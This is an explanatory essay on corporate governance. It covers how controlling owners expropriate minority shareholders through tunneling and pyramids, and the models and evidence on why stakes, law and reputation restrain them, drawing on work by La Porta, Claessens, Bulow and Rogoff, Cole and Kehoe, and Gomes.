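# Why controlling owners refrain from expropriating minority investors

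## What can a controlling owner take, and why do people still buy minority shares?

Companies raise money by selling shares, but most people who buy them get little say in how the company spends that money. In much of the world, a single person, family or government holds enough votes to make every important decision, and can use that power to move money away from the other shareholders. Economists call this the expropriation of minority investors. It is one of the main subjects of corporate governance, the study of how the people who finance companies make sure they get a return. In many countries the law does little to stop expropriation, yet many controlling owners take less than they could. Since the late 1990s, economists have built models and collected evidence to explain why.

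### Votes and profits

The *controller* is the person, family or entity whose votes decide what a company does. If a founder's family can fill every board seat at a publicly traded cement company, the family is the controller. A *minority investor* is a shareholder who cannot outvote the controller, such as a schoolteacher with two hundred shares or a pension fund with 8% of the company.

An ordinary share carries a vote and a claim to part of the profits, but a controller can have a much larger fraction of the votes than of the profits. The controller's fraction of the profits is its *cash-flow stake*, written α in formulas, and the fraction of the votes it commands is its *control rights*. Suppose the family owns 55% of a holding company, which owns 55% of the cement company. The family decides how the holding company votes, so it commands 55% of the votes in the cement company. But if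 the cement company pays 100 in dividends, 55 goes to the holding company and only 30.25 reaches the family, so α is about 0.3. Adding another company to the chain, again with a 55% stake, cuts the family's share of the profits to below 17%, but the family still commands 55% of the votes.

Economists call such a chain a pyramid. Business families also use cross-shareholdings, where companies in a group own shares in one another and the family directs how they all vote. La Porta, Lopez-De-Silanes and Shleifer (1999), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, traced the ultimate owners of large companies in 27 wealthy economies. Except where the law protected shareholders very well, relatively few companies lacked a controller. The controller typically was a family or the state and had power well beyond its cash-flow stake. This contradicted Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's picture, drawn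 from American companies in the 1930s, of corporations owned by many small shareholders and run by professional managers.

In Asia, the controlling owner is usually a family. *Corporate Governance in Asia* (Claessens and Fan, 2002) cites a sample of 2,980 listed companies in nine economies where the family's votes often exceeded its claim on the profits. Pyramids and cross-shareholdings are common in Korea and Taiwan, but almost 80% of controlling shareholders in Thailand use neither.

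### The forms of taking

*Expropriation* is any taking by the controller of value that belongs to minority investors, lawful or not. The simplest case is a family that pockets the cement company's takings. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2000), in *Investor protection and corporate governance*, list less obvious ones. Insiders, meaning managers and controllers, can sell the company's products (transfer pricing) or assets (asset stripping) at low prices to a firm they own. They can make the company issue new shares to them cheaply, which shrinks everyone else's portion (dilution). They can also take the company's business opportunities for themselves, give management jobs to possibly unqualified relatives, or overpay themselves. Transfer pricing, asset stripping and dilution are often legal, they note, but do about as much harm to the other shareholders as theft.

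*Tunneling* is expropriation that moves assets or profits from the company to the controller, as when the family's private trading firm buys cement below the market price and resells it. *Propping* is the reverse, as when the family uses its own money to pay the cement company's overdue bank loan and keep the company in business.

*Private benefits of control* is a wider term that covers everything of value that the controller gets and the other shareholders do not. It includes the proceeds of tunneling, but also a founder's pleasure in seeing the family name on the factory gate, which may cost minority shareholders nothing. A controller can therefore enjoy private benefits without expropriating anyone, so a measure of private benefits is at best a rough measure of expropriation.

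### One sale in numbers

Suppose the family gets 30% of the cement company's profits and owns all of a private property firm. The cement company owns a plot of land worth 100, and the family makes it sell the land to the property firm for 60.

The cement company has given up 100 and received 60, so it has lost 40 and the property firm has gained 40. The family owns all of the property firm and keeps the whole gain. It also owns 30% of the cement company, so it bears 12 of the loss. The minority investors own the other 70%, so they bear 28 and get nothing in return.

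| | Gain in the property firm | Loss in the cement company | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | +40 | −12 | +28 |
| Minority investors | 0 | −28 | −28 |

The sale has created no value, so the family gains exactly what the minority investors lose, which is (1 − α) times the amount moved. With a cash-flow stake of 10% the family would gain 36, and with 100% it would gain nothing, because it would bear the whole loss itself. The family's votes determine whether it can push the sale through, but they don't affect how much it gains. A pyramid that preserves those votes while reducing the cash-flow stake therefore makes tunneling more tempting.

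*The law and economics of self-dealing* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with the same structure, except that the controller owns only part of the firm on the other side. In it, a Mr James owns 60% of a listed food manufacturer and 90% of a chain of hardware stores, and he proposes that the manufacturer buy the chain's idle trucks. If the manufacturer overpays by $100, his shares in it lose $60 and his shares in the hardware chain gain $90, so he is $30 better off. The manufacturer's other shareholders lose $40, and the hardware chain's minority owners gain $10. If Mr James owned 60% of both firms, he would gain nothing from the overpayment.

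Djankov and colleagues sent the case to lawyers in 102 countries and asked how the law there would treat it. They deliberately chose trucks that the manufacturer could use to expand its sales. The two firms might have made the same deal at a fair price, so an outsider reviewing it afterwards has to argue about what second-hand trucks are worth. The land sale raises the same problem in practice. The sum above assumes we know the land is worth 100, but a real controller would probably present a valuation of 60. This difficulty is one reason why, as Djankov and colleagues observe, no society finds it practical to ban all dealings between a company and its controller.

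The law can make it wasteful for insiders to divert profits. La Porta and colleagues describe the extreme case of no legal protection, in which insiders can divert profits at no cost. As the rules improve, insiders have to use intermediary companies and more roundabout schemes, which use up some of the money. Suppose that 10 of the 40 goes on lawyers and shell companies. The family now receives 30 but loses 12 through its stake, so it is 18 ahead, while the minority investors still lose 28. Once the waste reaches 28, the family gains nothing by taking the money. La Porta and colleagues write that at some point paying dividends may be the better course.

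### What buyers pay for control

Nobody can observe expropriation directly on a large scale, because controllers who take money have good reason to hide it. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* summarises an indirect measure that Luigi Zingales and Alexander Dyck found. When a controlling block of shares changes hands, the buyer often pays more per share than the price on the exchange. The premium should reflect the benefits the buyer expects to get from control that other shareholders will not receive. If a company has 100 shares trading at 1 each and a buyer pays 44 for a block of 30, the buyer has paid 14 for control, or 14% of the value of the company's equity.

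That is also the average they found across 393 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries. The estimates ranged from −4% in Japan, where buyers of control paid less than the market price, to +65% in Brazil. The Czech Republic, Italy, Mexico and Turkey also had high values. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and several other countries, control was worth 3% or less.

These numbers should be read with caution because buyers may pay for prestige as well as for the chance to tunnel. The 393 sales also cover 39 countries, or about ten per country, so a few unusual deals could strongly affect any one country's value. Still, the values vary so widely between countries that chance is unlikely to explain all of the variation. The Russian oil companies are among the extreme cases. According to Chicago Booth, their insiders diverted a large fraction of the profits by selling oil to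 their own firms below the market price, repeating the method of the land sale with every shipment.

### The puzzle

When the schoolteacher pays for newly issued shares, the cement company gets her money and the family needs nothing further from her. La Porta and colleagues contrast outside investors with employees and suppliers, who run less risk of mistreatment because the firm still needs them. A kiln worker whom the family cheats, for example, can stop working. La Porta and colleagues conclude that where the law gives outside investors no protection, no rational outsider would finance the firm unless its insiders had a strong reputation.

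In 2000 the economist Armando Gomes pointed out that minority shares were valuable even in countries with weak legal protection. In a sample of 49 countries, many of them with weak protection, the shares held by minority investors were worth on average more than 40% of national product. Many people had bought these shares even though controlling owners seemed free to ignore their claims, which should have made the shares close to worthless.

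Buyers of minority shares seem to know the risk and pay less because of it. Claessens and Fan, surveying the research on Asia, conclude that investors anticipate trouble where control rights far exceed cash-flow stakes, and discount the shares. But a discount can attract buyers only if they expect the controller to leave them something. Suppose the cement company is worth 200, including its land, and the family offers 70% of it to the public. That stake would be worth 140 if the family took nothing. Buyers who foresee the land sale will pay 112, because they expect to lose 28. Buyers who expect the family to take everything will pay nothing. A price above zero therefore means that buyers expect the controller to hold back to some extent, but it doesn't explain why they are right.

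The discount also gives the family a motive to hold back, at least at the start. With the 10 of waste from before, the family gets 112 from the public, keeps 30% of a company now worth 160, which is 48, and receives 30 from the land deal after costs, for a total of 190. If it could have credibly promised to leave the land alone, it would have had 200. The buyers expect the taking and pay less for their shares, so the family bears all of the waste. The cement company may also have needed 140 for a new kiln, in which case 112 would not be enough. The family would therefore like to commit to leaving the land alone, but once the shares are sold, the land deal is profitable for it again, and the buyers know this.

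Law is one way to enforce the promise, and it clearly matters. Gomes's 40% figure came from work by La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes, Shleifer and Robert Vishny. *The Strongest Capital Markets are in Common Law Countries* (1997), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that they found much larger stock markets relative to national product in countries with English-style common law than in countries whose codes descend from Napoleon's. They had earlier found investor rights strongest in the first group and weakest in the second. The 40% is therefore an average over very unequal cases, including countries where legal protection largely explains why people buy minority shares.

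Law does not explain everything, though. When the same economists looked at how much outside money individual companies raised, they found a much smaller gap between legal traditions. They had this data only for large, well-established companies, and concluded that the largest can raise money wherever they are based. Something other than law seems to reassure the people who lend to those companies or buy their shares. France is also hard to explain by law alone. It belongs to the legal family with the weakest investor rights, yet Zingales and Dyck put the value of control there at 3% or less.

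Part of the answer could be that buyers make mistakes. La Porta and colleagues allow that bubbles, as well as reputations, can help companies raise funds. Djankov and colleagues doubt that market forces are enough on their own, and point out that virtually no society relies on them alone, because the temptation to take the money and run is too great. Economists have nevertheless proposed several restraints that could work even where courts and regulators are weak. A controller with a large cash-flow stake bears much of the loss from what it takes, and some models use this to calculate how much it will take. A family that expects to need outside capital for the next kiln has a reason to treat the investors who funded this one fairly. Investors also remember past conduct, and Gomes proposed that a reputation built this way can stand in for legal protection. Dividends go to all shareholders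 in proportion to their shares, and the controller can no longer divert money once it has been paid out. Outsiders may also restrain a family, since journalists can embarrass it, it values the good opinion of neighbours and business partners, and tax inspectors, who want their share of the same profits, may ask why the land went for 60.

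## How far does the controller's own stake in the profits hold the controller back?

If the family had held a larger cash-flow stake in the cement company, it would have borne more of the company's loss on the land sale and had less reason to go ahead. Michael Jensen and William Meckling similarly argued in 1976 that managers who spend company money on their own comforts bear more of the cost when they own more of the company. Later economists turned this argument into a formula for how much a controller will take.

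### A one-period model

*Corporate Governance in the Asian Financial Crisis* (Johnson, Boone and colleagues, 1999), which examines why some markets fell much further than others in 1997-98, gives a simple model of how the controller's own stake limits expropriation. *Propping and Tunnelling* (Friedman, Johnson and Mitton, 2003) builds a longer model on this one.

A company has funds I, and its controller has a cash-flow stake of α. The controller first steals an amount S, where "stealing" covers any expropriation. The company then invests the remaining I − S at a gross return R, so if R = 1.3, every 100 invested returns 130. The controller receives a fraction α of the proceeds.

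Stealing also costs the controller S²/2k. This stands for lawyers, shell companies and legal risk, and a higher k means weaker investor protection and cheaper theft. Because S is squared, stealing twice as much costs four times as much. The first small theft is almost free, and each further one costs more than the last. The controller's total payoff is therefore

αR(I − S) + S − S²/2k

To find the best amount to steal, suppose the controller has already taken S and is considering one more unit. It would gain that unit, worth 1. It would lose αR, its share of what the company would have earned by investing the unit. The cost of stealing would also go up by S/k, which is the slope of S²/2k. Taking more pays as long as 1 is greater than αR + S/k, so the controller stops when the two are equal:

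1 = αR + S/k, which gives S = k(1 − αR)

Suppose the cement company has 100 to invest, with R = 1.3 and k = 60. If the family's stake is 30%, each unit left in the company brings the family 0.39, so it gains 0.61 by stealing the first unit. It stops after taking 36.6, when the cost of stealing one more unit reaches 0.61. If its stake is 60%, each unit left in the company brings the family 0.78, so it gains only 0.22 by stealing the first unit and stops at 13.2.

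| Cash-flow stake | Amount stolen | Controller's gain from stealing | Minority investors' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.2 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| 30% | 36.6 | 11.2 | 33.3 |
| 60% | 13.2 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| 77% or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns compare each outcome with no stealing. The minority investors lose far more than the controller gains. When the controller holds a 30% stake, the difference is about 22. Half of this is the cost of stealing, and the other half is the profit the company would have made on the missing money.

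Stronger law can reduce theft about as much as a larger stake can. If k falls from 60 to 20, a family with a 30% stake steals 12.2, slightly less than a family with a 60% stake steals when k is 60. The stake also matters less when the law is strong. Doubling it from 30% to 60% reduces theft by 23.4 when k is 60, but by only 7.8 when k is 20.

If stealing cost nothing, the last term of the payoff would disappear, leaving αRI + (1 − αR)S. This grows with every unit stolen as long as αR is below 1, so the controller would take all 100. When R is 1.3, a 60% owner would therefore steal as much as a 10% owner, and only an owner with at least 77% of the profits would steal nothing. A cash-flow stake therefore restrains most controllers only if stealing also costs them something.

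A higher return R restrains the controller, as a larger stake does. When R falls, stealing becomes more attractive, which is how Johnson and colleagues explain part of the Asian crisis. The formula leaves out voting rights because the controller in this model already has complete control.

### Valuations in 27 countries

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2002), in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation*, tested a close relative of this model. Their controller steals from the profits after the company has invested, so the return no longer affects how much it takes. If the cost again rises with the square of the theft, the controller takes a fraction k(1 − α) of the profits. (La Porta and colleagues use k for the strength of protection, but here it keeps the meaning it has in Johnson and colleagues' formula.) The rest goes to shareholders and determines the company's Tobin's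 q, its market value divided by the value of its assets:

q = R(1 − k(1 − α))

If this is right, q should be higher where the law is stronger and where the controller has a larger stake. Each extra point of that stake should also raise q more where the law is weak.

To test this, La Porta and colleagues studied 539 companies from 27 wealthy economies, mostly using data from 1995 and 1996. In each country they took the largest non-financial companies in which one shareholder held more than 10% of the votes, about 20 per country. They traced each controller's cash-flow stake through any chain of companies in between. They measured legal protection by whether a country's company law came from English common law, and by a score from 0 to 6 for particular shareholder rights. They also adjusted for recent sales growth, since investors pay more for growing companies whether or not the controller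 is expropriating minority shareholders.

The median q was 1.37 in common-law countries and 1.20 in the others, and after the adjustments the estimated gap was 0.28. A larger stake for the controller also raised q, as the theory predicts, but by much less than legal origin did. Raising the stake from 20% to 30% added 0.026 to q in civil-law countries, whose codes descend from Roman law, and 0.016 in common-law countries. When the score for shareholder rights replaced legal origin in the estimates, the increases were 0.05 where protection was weak and 0.03 where it was strong. La Porta and colleagues call the effect small, even in civil-law countries.

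In the first set of estimates, a controller in a civil-law country would have to go from owning none of the profits to all of them to raise q by 0.26, about as much as common law does. The statistical evidence for the stake is also modest. In the estimates that use legal origin, a result this strong would occur by chance about one time in eighteen if the stake had no effect. The difference between strong-law and weak-law countries was not statistically significant.

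These figures may understate the stake's effect. The largest companies face public scrutiny and often have foreign shareholders or a foreign stock exchange listing, so their controllers may behave better than others with the same stake. La Porta and colleagues also treated everyone with more than 10% of the votes as having full control. If power keeps growing with votes, and people with more of the profits tend to have more of the votes, then a larger stake brings both a stronger reason to hold back and a greater ability to take, and the two effects would partly cancel out in the data. The stake did have a larger effect when they looked only at the 422 companies with a single large shareholder.

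### Votes and profits in East Asia

Economists call the restraint that comes from the cash-flow stake the *incentive effect*. The opposing *entrenchment effect* comes from votes, which make it harder for anyone else to stop or remove the controller. In the formula, votes would matter if they made stealing cheaper and so raised k.

The effect of a controller's profit stake is difficult to separate from the effect of its votes in companies where every share carries one vote, because the two rise together. Pyramids and cross-shareholdings separate stakes from votes, which is why Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002) studied East Asia in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*. Their sample was 1,301 publicly traded companies in Hong Kong, Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand, with data from the end of 1996,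 just before the Asian financial crisis. They left out banks and regulated utilities, as well as Japan, where most companies have no dominant owner.

For each company, they traced the largest shareholder's votes and share of the profits through the chain of ownership, counting the smallest stake in the chain as that shareholder's share of the votes. They compared these figures with the ratio of the company's market value to the book value of its assets, which is close to Tobin's q, and adjusted for sales growth, investment, age, size and industry.

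A company was worth 6.4% more when its controller's stake was one standard deviation (about 12 percentage points) above average. It was worth 5.3% less when the gap between the controller's votes and its smaller stake was one standard deviation (about 7 points) above average.

These estimates imply that if one controller has 10 percentage points more of both the votes and the profits than another, its company's ratio of market to book value should be about 0.07 higher. If it has 10 points more of the votes but the same share of the profits, the ratio should be about 0.10 lower. If it has the same votes but 10 points less of the profits, the ratio should be about 0.18 lower, or roughly 12% of the average company's value, because its stake is smaller and the gap between its share of the votes and its share of the profits is wider. This is consistent with share buyers fearing controllers who,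 as in a pyramid, have a larger share of the votes than of the profits.

Results for individual economies were less consistent. A larger stake went with a higher value in six of the eight economies, although the link was not statistically significant in the Philippines, which had only 77 companies. A larger stake went with a lower value in Singapore and Taiwan, but Singapore's negative result disappeared when Claessens and colleagues removed state-controlled companies. The estimates were especially large in Indonesia and South Korea, which they count among the economies with weaker corporate governance, where the formula suggests that the stake should matter most. A wider gap between votes and profits went with a lower value in all eight economies, but the link was statistically significant only in Hong Kong, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand.

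The discount for extra votes also varied with the kind of controller. It appeared in family-controlled companies and, less clearly, in state-controlled ones. It was not significant when the controller was a bank or another company without a dominant owner of its own. Claessens and colleagues suggest that managers of such institutions have fewer ways to divert money to themselves.

All of this evidence concerns share prices, and a low price doesn't prove expropriation. It might instead mean that a family at the top of a tall pyramid is too far away to supervise the companies at the bottom. Claessens and colleagues doubt this, because in more than two thirds of the companies with a dominant owner, the managers came from the controlling family. They also got similar results for family-run companies and for companies with outside managers. However, they could trace ownership only through listed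 companies, and only 14 of Samsung's 55 affiliated firms were listed at the end of 1996. Some controllers probably had more votes, and more of the profits, than the figures show.

### When the controller chooses the stake

The formula treats α as given, but controllers can buy and sell shares. A controller that thinks the market has overvalued its company might sell some of its shares while keeping its votes. If the price later fell to a sensible level, an economist would find a low value and a wide gap between the controller's votes and its share of the profits, even though the gap had not caused the low value. Claessens and colleagues consider this unlikely because many controllers would have to change their holdings quickly and often, and ownership in the region's largest companies was fairly stable.

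La Porta and colleagues also defend their results by arguing that ownership is stable and mostly reflects the history of a company and its founding family. But they acknowledge that controllers may hold smaller stakes in countries with good legal protection, which would make it hard to separate the effect of stakes from the effect of law. When they compared each stake only with others in the same country, the stake's estimated effect on q barely changed, although the statistical evidence for it was still modest. This comparison accounts for differences between countries but not between companies in the same country, where one controller may keep a large stake as a pledge of good conduct and another because nobody will buy the shares.

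Larraín and Tapia (2012), in *Controlling Shareholders and Firm Value*, model a founder who bargains with an outside investor over who will run the company and how much each will put in. Whoever ends up in control could run off with part of the company's capital, and no court would punish the theft. Partners and lenders know this, so they only agree to arrangements in which the controller has enough at stake to prefer staying honest. A talented controller's company earns more, so the controller loses more by running off and can win their trust with a smaller stake. In terms of the one-period formula's αR, a high R makes up for a low α.

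In the resulting arrangements, nobody steals, and companies differ in value only because their controllers differ in talent. Value still varies with the size of the stake, because talented founders can keep control with small stakes, while less talented founders and outside investors need larger ones. An economist looking only at stakes and values could easily mistake this sorting for the effect of the stake on theft. Larraín and Tapia's model does not show that La Porta and colleagues or Claessens and colleagues made this mistake, but it would be hard to rule out from the statistics in those studies.

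### A curve instead of a line

Company value in East Asia rose and fell as the largest shareholder's share of the profits increased, although the formula suggests that a larger stake should always help until theft stops. Companies whose largest shareholder had 41% to 50% of the profits were worth less on average than those where it had 36% to 40%. Value peaked at 51% to 55% and then fell. Value also varied unevenly with the gap between the largest shareholder's percentage of the votes and of the profits. Companies with a gap of 11 to 15 points were worth more than those with a smaller gap, and value fell steadily only beyond about 15 points.

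In 1988, Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found that the value of American companies rose until managers owned about 5% of the shares, fell until they owned 25%, and then rose again, as Larraín and Tapia describe it. The decline may have started at such a low stake because American managers entrenched themselves differently from East Asian controllers. According to Claessens and colleagues, American managers can block a takeover with few shares, while in East Asia takeovers were rare anyway and a controller needed a large block of votes to divert money.

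Larraín and Tapia found another curve among Chilean listed companies between 1990 and 2009. Tobin's q, averaged over five-year periods to smooth out swings in the stock market, rose until the controller owned about 25% of the shares, fell until about 75%, and then rose again. Very few controllers owned less than 20%, so the first rise depends on a handful of companies. The evidence for the fall is stronger, because the average controller owned 68%. In the worked example, a 68% owner would steal only about 7 of the company's 100, and a slightly larger stake would reduce the theft further. But Chilean companies whose controllers had stakes of about that size had a lower q than those whose controllers had smaller stakes.

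One possible explanation is that controllers with more shares are also more entrenched. Larraín and Tapia's own explanation is that less talented people need larger stakes to get control. Their data cannot show which is right. The ownership and company characteristics they measured explained at most 18% of the variation in value.

### Does the gap between votes and profits matter?

The studies disagree most about the effect of the gap. Claessens and colleagues found that it clearly reduced value. La Porta and colleagues added it to their own analysis and found no significant effect. Larraín and Tapia, who measured a similar gap between the shares a controller owns and the dividends it receives, found a mostly positive but also insignificant effect in Chile.

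The choice of companies probably accounts for some of this. In La Porta and colleagues' sample, controllers had on average 39% of the votes and 29% of the profits, a gap of 10 points, and Claessens and colleagues found a clear discount only when the gap exceeded 15 points. Half of the Chilean companies had no gap. La Porta and colleagues also studied only the largest companies, whose controllers may have other reasons not to expropriate minority investors.

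The estimated effect of the gap also depends on the method. Larraín and Tapia simulated 25,000 companies from their model and ran the usual statistical tests on them. The gap often seemed to reduce value, but its estimated effect became positive once they adjusted for company size and debt along with ownership. Because the same data can support either conclusion, a single estimate of the gap's effect deserves little confidence.

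Of the 27 countries La Porta and colleagues studied, 16 are in Western Europe, where the average gap between the controller's share of the votes and share of the profits varies from 1 point in Ireland to 19 in Sweden and 37 in the Netherlands. They also cite Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid, who found that German companies were worth more when banks owned more of their shares, which fits the incentive effect. Later evidence is less direct, because it concerns how much companies borrow. Friedman and colleagues expected companies to rely more on debt when their governance was poor. In Asia, companies whose largest shareholder owned 10 points more of the shares had a debt ratio 1.4 points lower. The relationship in Western Europe was in the same direction but much weaker. Friedman and colleagues also cite a 2001 study by Mara Faccio, Larry Lang and Leslie Young, who found that a wider gap between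 votes and profits went with more debt in Asia, but not in Europe.

Companies borrow for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about theft, but it does suggest that a result from Indonesia or Thailand may not hold in Germany or France. Even where the incentive effect is real, a controller with the average stake of 29% still has plenty to gain from stealing, and in the worked example would take more than a third of the company's funds. The one-period model also ends once the company pays out its profits, so a controller who cheats investors never has to ask them for money again.

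## Can a good name with investors stand in for legal protection?

Suppose instead that investors remember how a controller has treated them. Taking money from the company would gain the controller 30, net of all costs and its own share of the company's loss. But investors would then never finance it again, and it would give up 5 a year from next year on. The 5 is its share of the profit from kilns it could build only with outside capital.

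A gain next year is worth less to the controller than the same gain today. Its *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to a gain one year later. With δ at 0.9, a gain of 5 next year counts as 4.5 today, and a gain of 5 the year after counts as 4.05. The whole future of its access to capital is therefore worth

5δ + 5δ² + 5δ³ + … = 5δ/(1 − δ)

Restraint pays if 5δ/(1 − δ) is at least 30. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 5δ ≥ 30 − 30δ, so δ must be at least 30/35, or 6/7. A controller with exactly this discount factor values 30 today and 35 next year equally. If access is worth only 2 a year, δ must be at least 30/32, or 15/16, so the controller must be willing to wait a year for 32 instead of taking 30 today.

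| Yearly value of access | Lowest δ at which restraint pays | Largest yearly return the controller can demand for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.968 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.938 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0.857 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.750 | 33.3% |

The discount factor covers risk as well as impatience. Suppose a family would have a δ of 0.95 if it were sure of keeping the company, but each year it faces a 10% chance of losing it to a rival or the government. The family then weights next year's gain by 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, just below 6/7, so it takes the 30.

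The controller's stake also matters. With a 30% stake, the family gained 28 by moving 40 out of the cement company, so it would need a δ of at least 0.85 to hold back. With a 60% stake, it would gain only 16, and a δ of 0.76 would be enough. Because a larger stake already gives the controller some reason to hold back, concern for its reputation can restrain it even if it is less patient.

Even a very patient controller may still steal from investors. If investors expect theft whatever the controller does, they won't invest, so the controller has no access to financing to protect and no reason to refrain from stealing, which justifies their distrust. The condition on δ shows when trust is possible, assuming that investors refuse to finance controllers who have cheated. Whether they do is an empirical question.

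### When everyone knows the last year

The sum above goes on for ever. Suppose instead that everyone knows the cement company will build its last kiln in year 20 and need no outside money after that. Once investors have paid for that kiln, the family has no future access to outside money to protect, so it takes the 30. Investors can foresee this, so nobody buys shares in year 20. Year 19 then becomes the last year in which the family could raise money, and the same reasoning applies to year 19, year 18 and so on back to the start. Investors who reason this way, which economists call backward induction, would never buy a share.

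The family would also be tempted to take the money well before the last year. With a δ of 0.9, permanent access worth 5 a year has a value of 45 today, more than the 30 the family could take, but ten more years of access are worth only 29.3. The family would therefore take the money with ten years still to go, and investors would have to stay away even earlier.

Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *A survey of corporate governance*, describe this problem more generally. It can arise without a fixed date, as long as investors can foresee circumstances in which the controller would lose more by paying what it had promised than it would gain from raising more money. One example is a long cement boom that leaves the company rich enough to finance itself. Shleifer and Vishny think there is much truth in reputation models, but that reputation is "probably not the whole explanation" for why outsiders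 finance companies. They point out that in Douglas Diamond's 1989 model of corporate borrowing, creditors rely on the firm's reputation together with other protections that stop managers from removing assets.

Backward induction works only if everyone knows which year is the last, and knows that everyone else knows. In the prisoners' dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats. If they play it a known number of times, backward induction implies that they cheat in every round. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from this shared knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Few families know the year in which their company will stop needing money, so the backward induction argument is less of a problem for an ordinary manufacturer than for a company with a visible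 end, such as one that owns a single mine.

### A debtor that never needs to borrow again

A good name may fail to protect investors even if the owner always needs more money. Loans to governments resemble minority shares in a country with weak courts, because creditors cannot easily seize assets inside a sovereign country. In 1981 Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz argued that governments repay to keep a good name, so that they can borrow again when times are bad. *Sovereign Debt*, by Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff (1989), concluded that, under fairly general conditions, reputation cannot support lending to small countries, and that creditors lend only because they can directly sanction a country that does not pay.

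They argue that a government can default and use some of the money it had set aside for its creditors to insure itself against bad years, provided foreign institutions will sell it insurance for cash in advance. In a companion paper, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, they ask why any institution would refuse, other than the angry banks that hold the bad loans.

Cole and Kehoe (1997) replied to Bulow and Rogoff in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review*, starting with a simple case. A government has a project every second year that costs 100 and returns, say, 150 a year later. It has no money at first, so it borrows the 100 at 10% interest, repays 110 and keeps 40. Two years later it does the same.

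Now suppose the government repays nothing when the first 150 comes in. It spends 59.1 and deposits 90.9 with a Swiss bank, which honours its contracts with everyone, including governments that have defaulted. A year later the deposit has grown to 100 and pays for the next project. That project returns 150, and the government again deposits 90.9 and spends the rest. By defaulting once, it gets 59.1 every second year instead of 40, and it never needs to borrow again.

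Patience makes no difference here, because the government loses nothing when the lenders shut it out. It can use the money it kept in place of their loans. In the simple choice at the start, by contrast, the controller lost 5 a year whatever it did with the 30.

The proof for more complicated loans starts from the moment when the debt is largest, measured by its value today. From then on the government pays its lenders more than it receives from them. If it defaults at that moment and saves those payments, it can still afford everything it had planned and has money left over. Lenders can foresee this, so they never lend.

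A controller can do without outside investors only if it can take enough from the company. If the company needs 140 for a new kiln, a family that can take only 30 still has to raise most of the money from outsiders, while a family that can take nearly everything could pay for the kiln itself. If this reasoning carries over from governments to companies, reputation protects investors least where the law lets controllers take the most, even though investors there have the greatest need for protection.

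### How well the result has held up

Looking back on the debate in the World Economic Forum's *Why do countries repay their debts?* (2015), Bulow and Rogoff argued that experience in Greece and Argentina supported them. When international lenders decided that Greece's private creditors should take losses, they imposed a 53.5% write-down on debt under Greek law but could not force a significant one on debt under British law. If only reputation mattered, the governing law would have made no difference. US courts surprised the markets by ruling strongly in favour of Argentina's creditors. Benjamin Hébert and Jesse Schreger found that investors then thought a default much more likely, although a court ruling should not change the behaviour of a country that cares only about its good name.

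These cases show that creditors' legal rights matter, but they don't show that reputation has no effect where creditors have no rights. Bulow and Rogoff were also defending their own theory, and they doubt that any test could settle the matter. They also point out that economists who fit reputation models to real countries usually find that losing access to loans hurts a country too little to explain how much it borrows, so they add a direct punishment to the model. In the simple choice, access therefore seems to be worth closer to 2 a year than to 5.

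Cole and Kehoe accept that reputation among lenders alone cannot support lending, but they dispute that only sanctions can, because a government that breaks its word may also lose the trust of people who are not lenders. In their example, a government borrows from a bank and also hires workers every year for a second project, paying them only after the work is done. If it breaks its word to the bank or to the workers, the bank never lends to it again and the workers never work for it again. It can still save abroad, but savings do not replace the workers.

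Suppose 100 workers each produce 1.5 a year and earn 1, so the government gains 50 a year from their work. If it cheats everyone, it keeps the 110 it owes the bank and the 100 it owes the workers, but loses 50 a year from next year on. At 10% interest, that loss is worth 500 today, more than the 210 it would keep, so it pays what it owes. With only 20 workers, it would keep 130 by cheating and lose 10 a year, worth 100 today, so it would default. The bank could still lend it a smaller amount.

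This works only if the other relationship keeps its value for ever. Cole and Kehoe give the example of countries that cooperate to build a single space station. Once they have built it, the cooperation has no further value, so the threat of losing it cannot make anyone repay a debt. It also works only if the workers treat a default on the bank loan as a warning. If they keep working as long as they are paid, the bank's money is no safer than before. For a family company, the equivalent would be suppliers and employees who stop trusting a family that has cheated its shareholders.

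In a lecture on reputation and debt, Martins-da-Rocha (2014) lists ways that others have since found around the result. For example, Christian Hellwig and Guido Lorenzoni worked out a version of Bulow and Rogoff's model for the whole economy in 2009 and described a case in which countries can borrow. The original result is therefore a warning about what a defaulter can do next, but it doesn't rule out reputation in every case.

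### A small chance that the controller is honest

Both arguments against reputation assume that investors know exactly whom they are dealing with. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) dropped this assumption to explain why people in experiments often cooperate for a while when they play the prisoners' dilemma a known number of times. Backward induction implies that they never should. Kreps and his colleagues showed that cooperation can be rational if players are unsure about each other's options, motives or behaviour. A selfish player who might pass for a cooperative one can gain by cooperating in the early rounds, because the other player will then keep cooperating. Andreoni and Miller tested this model directly in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and reported that it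 appeared to predict play well.

Cole and Kehoe use the same idea to explain why workers might care about a bank loan. They suppose there is a tiny chance that the government is honest, meaning that breaking any contract hurts it directly. An honest government never cheats anyone, so a single broken promise proves that this one isn't honest. A selfish government then has to keep all its promises or lose everyone's trust.

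Gomes (2000), in *Going Public without Governance*, applied this reasoning to controllers and minority investors. In his model no law protects the minority investors, and they don't know whether the controller is honest. An honest controller leaves them their share of the profits, while a dishonest one would like to take it. Investors watch the controller's behavior and revise their opinion, which determines how much they will pay for shares. The controller owns most of the company at first. It doesn't want its whole fortune to depend on one company, so it sells its shares a few at a time.

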